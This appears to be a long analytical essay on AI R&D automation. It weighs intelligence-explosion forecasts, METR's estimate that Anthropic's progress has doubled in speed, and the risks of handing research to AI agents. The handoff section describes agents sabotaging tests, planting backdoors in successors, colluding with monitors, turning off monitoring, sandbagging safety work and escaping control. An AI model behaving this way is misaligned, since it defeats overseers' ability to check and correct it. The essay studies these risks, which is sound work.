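Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) grants that ideas get harder to find but argues that feedback could more than offset this. The central estimates of r that Chan and colleagues cite are all above 1, which supports that argument. These estimates are hard to reconcile with Naam's result, and the disagreement is partly about how much an additional parallel agent contributes. Better measurements of that contribution would be more useful than another general argument about diminishing returns.

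Newer evidence has also weakened one part of Naam's case. In September he saw no sign that progress was accelerating, but in November METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Naam called Anthropic's redactions to METR's report irresponsible. The redactions do make the estimate harder for outsiders to check, but they aren't evidence that it is wrong.

### How fast gradual progress could be

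In his essay for Hyperdimensional, Ball sketched what automated researchers might add to the fourfold yearly gain in efficiency. Because these gains compound, a fair comparison counts how many times efficiency doubles in a year.

| Ball's case | Efficiency gain per year | Doublings per year | Pace compared with human-led research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-led research | 4-fold | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| AI adds a fifth to the yearly figure | 4.8-fold | 2.3 | 1.1 |
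| AI doubles the yearly figure | 8-fold | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Ten times the researchers, ten times the yearly figure | 40-fold | 5.3 | 2.7 |

Ball thought the last case unlikely. But Cotra estimates that a company must improve its algorithms two to three times as fast to double its overall rate of progress. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic has already passed Ball's eightfold case and may be near the one he thought unlikely. The low end of METR's range would fit his more modest cases.

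Even the modest forecasts involve rapid change. Ball compares them to a car passing at 300 miles per hour instead of 200. A bystander might not notice the difference, but anyone inside would. He called it "probably the conservative forecast" that AI would advance faster in 2026 than in any earlier year, partly because companies were about to open far larger data centres. Lambert expects AI to take over most of the engineering and much of the routine research, including some choices about a model's design. He thinks this could produce systems that can replace most remote workers, but he doubts it will bring the new paradigms needed for abilities such as continual learning, where a model keeps learning after release.

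Others who doubt Anthropic's timetable are also measured. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes Arun Rao of UCLA, who expects "a longer journey", and Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who points to shortages of data and compute. Naam expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has, and admits he could be underestimating it, as other forecasters have. Smith is agnostic about an explosion but doubts the question matters much in practice, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way.

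## The view that handing over the work is the danger, at any speed

The two views described so far disagree about how fast AI research will go. A third view is that people could lose control of AI development even if it never speeds up much, because companies are giving the work to systems they can't fully check.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, make this case in the most detail in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). They start from the fact that no company can yet guarantee that a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its developers intended. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned. If companies keep handing research to such systems, they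 argue, there is a significant chance that a company will eventually give control of its research to a misaligned agent without knowing.

An intelligence explosion would make this worse by leaving people less time to notice, but the argument doesn't depend on one. Pistillo and colleagues think the risks could begin to appear with today's agents.

### From doing the work to choosing it

The paper divides handoff into doing research, reviewing it and deciding what to do next. Of these, companies have handed over decisions the least.

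Each time a company hands a step to AI, the pressure to hand over another grows, because the remaining human steps become the bottleneck. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person, so removing the wait would cut a typical session to about a fifth of its length. A rival that removed the wait first might gain a lasting lead. Pistillo and colleagues therefore expect competition to push companies into giving up human steps one after another.

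The tasks also become more abstract. An agent that speeds up code on a chip can affect only how efficiently a model runs, but an automated researcher that designs new networks and works on alignment can affect what the next model is like and how the company tests it. If that researcher were misaligned, it could favour designs that are hard to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste time and compute. Such choices are harder to catch than a bad line of code, because a poor research priority can look like an honest difference of opinion.

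### Reviewers who see less and know less

Human attention does not grow with the agents' output. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches human safety reviewers at either Anthropic or OpenAI.

A tiny share doesn't prove that oversight is poor. Most of what agents do is routine, and a good filter could put the dangerous cases among the 50. The estimate also covers only one point in time, so it can't show how fast the share is falling. A better measure would be the number of serious problems that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss, but no company has published a test of its human reviewers.

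Human approval may also mean less than it appears to. The paper cites an Anthropic trial in which researchers secretly assigned AI agents an option to favour, and the people working with them chose that option 86% of the time. This figure alone doesn't show how much the agents influenced people, since some may have chosen the same option unaided. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, distinguishes decision handoff, when AI systems make the choices, from trust handoff, when people depend on the systems not to turn against them. Trust handoff can come first, as in one ending of *AI 2027*, where executives and politicians go on arguing and giving orders for months while the AI systems obey only to appear loyal.

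Staff who stop doing the work may also lose the knowledge they need to judge it. As long as agents only carry out instructions, a researcher can compare the result with the goal. Once agents set research priorities, staff may no longer know which goals the agents are pursuing, or why. Anthropic has acknowledged that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand", and OpenAI has warned that people could become unable to oversee research they no longer understand.

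These warnings come from companies in a good position to know, but Pistillo and colleagues give no measurements of lost skill. The loss is still plausible, because junior researchers probably develop much of their judgement by running experiments that fail. A company that gives all those experiments to agents stops training its future supervisors. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, an essay about society as a whole, suggests that AI systems might later hand decisions back to people, and advises against dismantling human decision-making institutions in the meantime. The same advice applies to a company, because it can't easily take back work that nobody there remembers how to do.

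### How a flaw could reach the next model

An agent that filters training text, scores practice answers or writes tests can influence its successor. If it were misaligned, it could use this access to pass on its goals or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. It could also sabotage the tests, so that the company uses the flawed successor to build the model after that. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle", in which each model inherits the flaws of its predecessor and is more capable of acting on them.

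A model can also pass on flaws by accident. A post on an engineering blog, *Recursive Self-Improvement and the Problem of Drift*, gives the example of model collapse, in which quality falls when developers train each model on the output of the one before. Rare cases disappear first because a model seldom produces them. In the post's simulation, a program estimates a bell curve from 60 samples, draws 60 new samples from that curve, and repeats. On average, the variance (a measure of spread) shrinks by a sixtieth each round, so only about half is left after 40 rounds. Using real data for roughly a tenth of each round's sample slows the collapse but does not fully prevent it.

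The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose each generation of models keeps 99% of some intended property, such as honesty about failed experiments, and nothing corrects the loss. After ten generations the share left is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

or about 90%. Different assumptions about loss and repair give very different results.

| Hypothetical case | Left after 10 generations | Left after 50 generations |
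|---|---|---|
| 1% lost each time, no repair | 90% | 61% |
| 5% lost each time, no repair | 60% | 8% |
| 1% lost each time, half of each new loss repaired | 95% | 78% |
| 1% lost each time, half of the whole accumulated loss repaired | 99% | 99% |

The last two rows differ because of what the developer compares each new model with. A developer who compares it with the previous model sees only the latest small loss, and older losses become part of the standard. Comparing it with a fixed standard reveals the whole loss, so repairs can keep it from growing. The blog post describes a system called SAHOO that uses a fixed standard. It measures how far a model has drifted from its intended specification and stops the improvement cycle when the drift passes a threshold.

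Real systems could do better than the cases where faults go unrepaired, because companies look for faults and fix them. Developers can also train a new model afresh on human writing and change the method, so it is not simply a copy of the old one.

They could also do worse, because the calculation assumes that repair works equally well every time. If one model writes both the training tasks and the tests, a single blind spot can affect both, and nobody repairs the flaws it hides. A successor either has a backdoor or doesn't, so a backdoor would not fade by 1% a generation. And an agent trying to preserve a flaw would interfere with the repairs. The work on SAHOO also suggests that losses will be uneven. Factual correctness proved harder to keep stable than formal skills such as coding, so a model could improve on everything its developers measure easily while getting worse at the rest.

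The blog post links this to an older theoretical problem. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an agent that will build a successor only if it can prove the successor will act safely. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal theory can prove "if P is provable in this theory, then P is true" only if it can prove P. The agent therefore can't prove, as a general rule, that whatever its successor proves safe really is safe. Later work found partial ways around this obstacle, and its relevance to neural networks, which don't reason by formal proof, is disputed.

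### Replies

One reply is that AI can do much of the reviewing, because monitors work quickly and can read far more than people can. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, the human response was the slow part. The company's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

Pistillo and colleagues answer that monitors can share blind spots with the agents they watch, or collude with them. Agents can also avoid monitoring, and at OpenAI some have launched deployments with the monitoring turned off. These problems are a good reason not to rely on AI review alone, but a weaker objection to using several monitors with different training, which are less likely to miss the same things. Kokotajlo also allows that having AI systems watch one another might let people delegate decisions to them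 without having to trust them.

Another reply is that AI can speed up safety research along with everything else. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) supports this for ten known kinds of failure. The human comparison group consisted of 28 people who each had at least a year of technical safety experience and a paper on the relevant failure. But the study covered only failures that public benchmarks or automated tools can measure. It didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and the results may not carry over to open-ended research.

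Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) why that last step is so difficult. An automated safety programme has to estimate the probability that the next model is scheming, or secretly working against its developers. The estimate needs to be accurate as well as low. Nobody can measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced model directly, so researchers have to rely on indirect measures, and mistakes are likely to be harder to spot in automated work than in human work. Researchers could believe that a badly misaligned model is safe even if no agent had tried to mislead them.

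Assessing the next model is harder if it will also do safety research, because its assessors must then also judge whether people will be able to check that research well enough to assess the model after it. So success on known failures is useful, but it can't by itself justify handing over the whole safety programme.

Pistillo and colleagues do not answer this reply directly, but they warn that a misaligned agent could slow or subvert alignment research, and cite an OpenAI report on covert underperformance in safety research tasks. The opposite worry also deserves weight. If agents must wait for people to check everything, they will do less safety work, and the delay itself does harm when other dangers are growing.

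Companies also have commercial reasons to want reliable models. Customers leave products that fail, and a laboratory that can't trust its own agents wastes time and compute. The paper doesn't answer this directly either, but its account of competition suggests an answer, since the competition that rewards reliable products also rewards removing slow human checks. Customers can react only to failures they notice, so commercial pressure should work well against frequent, visible faults and much less well against a rare flaw that matters mainly when a model helps train its successor. Commercial pressure did not prevent the incidents of 2026, in which agents from all the leading companies escaped their developers' control for a time.

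### What holders of this view ask for

Pistillo and colleagues want the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set a standard for what companies must disclose about handoff. Companies would plant flaws in their agents' work and report how many got past both monitors and people. Airport security already tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. Companies would also report how much compute agents can spend without approval, which decisions only people may make, and how often staff reject deliberately bad proposals. Because companies now choose what to reveal, Pistillo and colleagues want outsiders to examine these reports.

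Others want to limit the handoff itself. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, calls for regulating the companies. She points out that the laboratories' plans to automate research necessarily mean less human oversight of the next models, when one might have expected the laboratories to plan for more after agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, was blunter, calling the move towards fully autonomous AI research "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" in an Associated Press report of September 2026, which Newsday published as *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Later that month the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel (2026), called for immediate limits in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*.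 In November the institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls for a pause in AI R&D as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. He doubts that anyone is a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with the companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research, which he calls "nebulous". Lifland also expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so it is possible to fear handing over the work and still expect rapid acceleration. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whom he was answering, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and believes it is possible to build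 AI safely.

Any company or country that holds back alone risks falling behind one that doesn't. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, treats this as a game theory problem in which each party decides whether to start recursive self-improvement while another faces the same choice. He also argues that there is still no clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes, which makes it hard for either party to know what its choice would lead to.

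## How much AI already contributes to building new models

All three views rely partly on claims about what AI systems do now. The systems' share of the work is fairly easy to document, but their effect on how fast models improve is harder to measure, because more code or more finished tasks may not produce a better model any sooner. Most of the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the systems being described and choose what to publish.

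### More code, and what it is worth

Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic. If anything, this figure is too low, because the company's method of tracing authorship has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from automatic code generators. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code.

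In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The figure had been flat for the company's first four years and began to climb when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, so AI agents are the likely cause. But Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but since nobody would have done it, the fixes didn't bring the next model forward by that much.

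Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies. He concluded that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. A simplified calculation shows how the answer can be so much lower than eight. Suppose coding has a weight of s in a researcher's output and everything else stays the same. Eight times the code then multiplies output by

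8^s

which is 2 if s is a third and about 1.5 if s is a fifth. Kwa's own models assume that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and drew roughly level by May 2026, so the assumption is only slightly generous on quality, but it could be badly wrong on length. Others at METR disagree with his modelling.

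Staff estimates of their own productivity are higher. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a literal fourfold gain very unlikely. It would require AI help to be as valuable as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they now work, at everything they do, including meetings and thinking.

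The poll covered only output on projects people would have done anyway. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat lower than fourfold, citing METR's research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already found an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

### Tests of research skill

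A test with a fixed goal doesn't rely on people's impressions. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

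The size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic could not expect to train its own models 52 times faster. Comparing Claude models with each other is more informative because the task stayed the same. In eleven months, Claude's results went from slightly below a skilled person's to far above them.

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, turns this kind of trial and error into a general method. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each candidate, and the search continues from the better ones. Its developers reported improvements on mathematical and computing tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classes AlphaEvolve with experiments that an automatic checker can score. The need for such a checker is the main limit on what AlphaEvolve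 shows about research as a whole, because someone must first find a problem worth solving and write an evaluator for it.

Anthropic's safety project of April 2026, in which agents designed every experiment themselves, asked how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The weak supervisor's own performance set the floor, and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers set the ceiling. The score was the share of that gap which a method recovered:

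(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a compute cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Two people would work about 80 hours in a normal week, so the agents had perhaps ten times as long, though they worked in parallel. The gain transferred poorly to full-size models, which suggests that some of it was specific to the small models and the scoring rule.

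Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher working with Claude took a detour that set the investigation back. It showed various models the work up to each moment and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. Anthropic's best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

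These moments favour the models, because Anthropic chose them for having a human decision that left room for improvement. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose a model took over all such decisions and a share q of them were ones that people get wrong. It would beat the researcher in

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

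of cases, which passes one half only if q is above about 68%. Unless researchers go astray in more than two-thirds of their decisions, they should still choose the next step themselves. They could gain a good deal from a second opinion, however, if they can recognise when it is better than their own.

### How much of the whole job

Code and tests cover only parts of AI research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, proposes tracking the share of all the company's AI R&D that AI performs. Bodkin and colleagues report that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, on the Epoch AI scale described earlier. Over 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher, so on most tasks Claude did large pieces while a person still made the decisions.

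Under Amdahl's law, the 26% alone implies only a limited speedup. Even if the tasks Claude leads had once taken 26% of research time and now took none, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the overall speed, the other 74% would also have to go about one and a half times as fast. That is quite possible, since Claude helps with nearly all of it, but the rating doesn't measure how much time the help saves. The rating is also Anthropic's assessment of its own work.

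In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company warned that the pace of overall progress would probably not rise as fast as its figures for code and experiments.

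OpenAI's research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this figure counts running time, so an agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery in the same time. In Naam's comparison, OpenAI's token use per researcher grew far faster than the number of experiments, which is a reason to take this problem seriously.

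OpenAI published a second account in November, stressing how much its agents' performance varies by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

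The 46% is consistent with Naam's figure of 12 minutes, which is the length of task that OpenAI's agents can complete 80% of the time. Agents become less reliable as tasks get longer, so one that is dependable for only a few minutes can still finish almost half of much longer jobs. How useful that is depends on how easily a researcher can spot the failures.

Anthropic reports a higher success rate on its hardest category of work, the most open-ended coding sessions. The rate was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The two companies' numbers are not comparable because Anthropic used a Claude model to judge whether sessions succeeded, and the companies sorted their tasks differently.

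### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. Lorica notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

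The main estimate of acceleration uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that this score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's broader judgement of a twofold acceleration covers only well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

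Some of the acceleration is visible only in unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that results from the public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Mythos arrived, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace. Adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single-jump explanation hard to defend. Outsiders therefore can't test the most important data points.

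METR gets a lower estimate of 1.4 when it combines all developers' models. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Which explanation is correct matters a great deal for understanding what happened at Anthropic, but neither shows that other companies have accelerated as much.

METR credits AI with 80% of the acceleration, but this share is a guess. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stresses that METR cited no decisive evidence on the cause. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues used combines the 80% share with another uncertain number, the 1.9-fold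 acceleration. That acceleration is 0.9 above the old pace, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. If the acceleration were 1.4-fold instead, the same 80% would give a speed-up of about 1.3-fold.

Readers can't check the attribution because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. The terms of access let the company remove any non-public information, and it said it wanted to protect details that could speed up other developers. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it in full might not have settled the disagreement.

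Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. The public version of a document it released in August said that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The agreement is only modest support, because both estimates draw on Anthropic's data. It is somewhat stronger evidence because METR's team, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

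### Faster researchers or more chips

METR ruled out training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but Anthropic also uses compute to test research ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's estimate of AI's contribution includes some of the effect of this experimental compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips.

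His calculation uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and AI, and compute means research compute. The table shows the formula's output when each input grows by a given factor.

| Case | Labour | Research compute | Software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only compute doubles | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
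| Only labour doubles | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both double | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Labour needed to double progress alone | 3.5 | 1 | 2.0 |

The last row comes from solving labour^0.55 = 2, which gives labour = 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. Anthropic could have doubled its software progress by increasing research labour alone 3.5-fold, or by doubling both research labour and research compute. An outsider who sees only the doubling can't tell these cases apart.

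Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic increased research compute in step with the gain from AI. If AI multiplies labour by K and the company multiplies compute by K as well, progress grows by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

with 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms, coming from labour and 45% from compute. Applying that split to METR's 80% leaves 44% for AI and 36% for research compute, with METR's remaining 20% still unexplained. AI would still be the largest factor, but its share would fall below half. In terms of METR's 1.9, AI's direct contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.3 instead of 1.7.

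The argument's most contestable assumption is about compute. To add compute, Anthropic has to buy chips or take them from training and customers. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli treats the cost of each additional unit of compute as constant and admits that this is probably false. If the cost rises steeply, Anthropic would have added less compute and AI would deserve more of the credit. By his numbers, AI's share returns to 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold each time compute doubles.

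*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But that total includes training and serving customers as well as research. Compute was also growing quickly in the period before October 2025, when progress was slower. Growth at that earlier rate may only have offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, so Tadepalli's argument depends on research compute having grown faster since then.

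Whether AI caused the acceleration also depends on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought chips because its agents were producing more experiments than it could run, it wouldn't have bought them without AI, and METR could reasonably credit AI with the result. But Tadepalli is right to separate the contribution of AI from that of the added chips when asking whether acceleration could sustain itself with fixed compute. His objection doesn't reduce the measured acceleration, but it implies that future acceleration depends more on the supply of chips. He also concludes that this strengthens the case for regulations that restrict research compute.

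### When agents must find their own way

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an agent could do research alone, which none of these measurements covers. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data meets data unlike its training examples. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and separate credits for computing chips. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

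The agents handled all the engineering. They repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the study's collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck on errors. The graders found that the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own, but the agents responded poorly when those hypotheses failed. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests, and then spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that nothing would work. A reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

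Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. One experiment, repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, produced many of the same faults, so a quirk of one model or its software is a less likely explanation. But the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because the company had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI R&D. More capable models have appeared since.

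In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) tested six AI models in October, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models read seven recent papers on language processing, and for each paper they proposed five small experiments, predicted the results and ranked the proposals. Separate agents then tried to carry out all 415 proposals, regardless of rank, and three AI auditors judged the outcomes.

The auditors and two further AI judges considered 194 of the proposals sound, valuable and new. The models were less successful at ranking their proposals. A model's first choice was the most valuable experiment more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the first experiment the model had written down. The models also tended to propose similar experiments. On one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same check.

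The small scale may hide some skill at ranking, and the auditors were AI models. Each experiment also had to fit into 45 minutes on one chip, so the test doesn't measure how well a model would choose a project lasting months. Still, the result agrees with Anthropic's next-step test. Models can suggest many worthwhile things to try but are not yet reliable at choosing among them.

A company that chooses experiments poorly can compensate by running more of them, which takes compute. Barlark quotes two researchers from Tadepalli's post. One says that people can now try ten ideas and see what sticks, and the other says that ideas and compute now limit the work, and code no longer does. Anthropic could therefore be improving its models twice as fast with agents that fail when left alone for a week, because staff supply the direction, agents do the engineering, and extra experiments compensate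 for uncertain judgement. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development requires open-ended research and how much is improving scores on well-defined measures. If it is mostly the latter, their result is weak evidence about how fast Anthropic can go.

### Data that would settle it

The most useful missing figure is probably research compute over time. Anthropic has started to report how it allocates compute, but one snapshot can't show whether the amount for experiments began to grow faster after October 2025. A quarterly series going back to 2024, with separate figures for training, experiments and serving customers, would test Tadepalli's argument directly. If growth in research compute did not speed up, his explanation fails. If research compute rose in step with researchers' productivity, METR's 80% is too high as a measure of what AI does with compute held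 fixed. METR could confirm the trend without publishing the amounts, if Anthropic allowed it.

A controlled trial would be better evidence on productivity than any survey. A company could randomly assign similar research projects to teams using its latest model or to teams using a model from a year earlier, with the same compute for both. It could then compare how long each team took to find an improvement that still worked in a large training run. This would slow down some projects, which is presumably why no company has published such a trial. Even a trial on 5% of projects would help show how much progress comes from AI making researchers faster and how much comes from having more chips.

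Tests of independent research need more questions and newer models. Kirgis and colleagues plan to use a larger set of papers. Mixing in unlabeled human submissions would show how much the graders' knowledge of the author affects their scores. Kanke's method could also be run at a larger scale, with human researchers ranking the same experiments for comparison. Fixed benchmarks will become less useful as models outgrow them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

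Evidence from outside the companies would be valuable because no company can redact it. In an August 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. These records omit whatever a laboratory keeps secret, and AI may speed up mathematics without speeding up AI research. The best way to check for the second problem would be to apply METR's method at OpenAI and Google as well, including each company's unreleased models and research compute.

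## Whether more research labour can make up for limited computing power

If a company could run a hundred times as many AI researchers as before but had no extra compute for their experiments, the new researchers might design each experiment more carefully, drop the unpromising ones and learn more from small trials. Or they might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Tadepalli's objection to METR's estimate of AI's share in Anthropic's acceleration used a formula that sets this elasticity to 1. Nobody knows the true value, but it matters a good deal whether it is below 1, because in standard models a fixed supply of compute would then cap the pace of research no matter how many researchers were added.

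### Two inputs to research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, start from an equation for how fast a company's algorithms improve:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the compute for experiments, and L is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. The function F combines K and L into a single amount of research effort, and θ only sets the scale. The exponent λ is at most 1. When it is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the speed of progress, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ sets how past progress affects that speed. If φ is below 1, each further 1% improvement takes more effort than the last.

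Substitution happens inside F, which has the same elasticity, σ, at every scale:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ), which Tadepalli used with γ at 0.45. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, so more of one adds little when the other is scarce, just as a firm with one van gains little from a tenth driver. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

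With equal weights and compute held fixed, research effort grows by these factors when labour grows a hundredfold or ten-thousandfold:

| Elasticity (σ) | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 2.5 | 35 | About 3,200 | None |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power is 0.5, a tenfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by 1.8, and the other 90% of the new researchers add almost nothing. If the elasticity is 2.5, additional researchers remain useful however many the company runs.

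The row for 0.83 corresponds to a case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, where ρ is −0.2. With that value, compute limits the speed-up in software progress to a factor of about 30, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about 12 days. An elasticity slightly below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration but still allows a jump that most people would call an explosion.

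### When the loop can sustain itself

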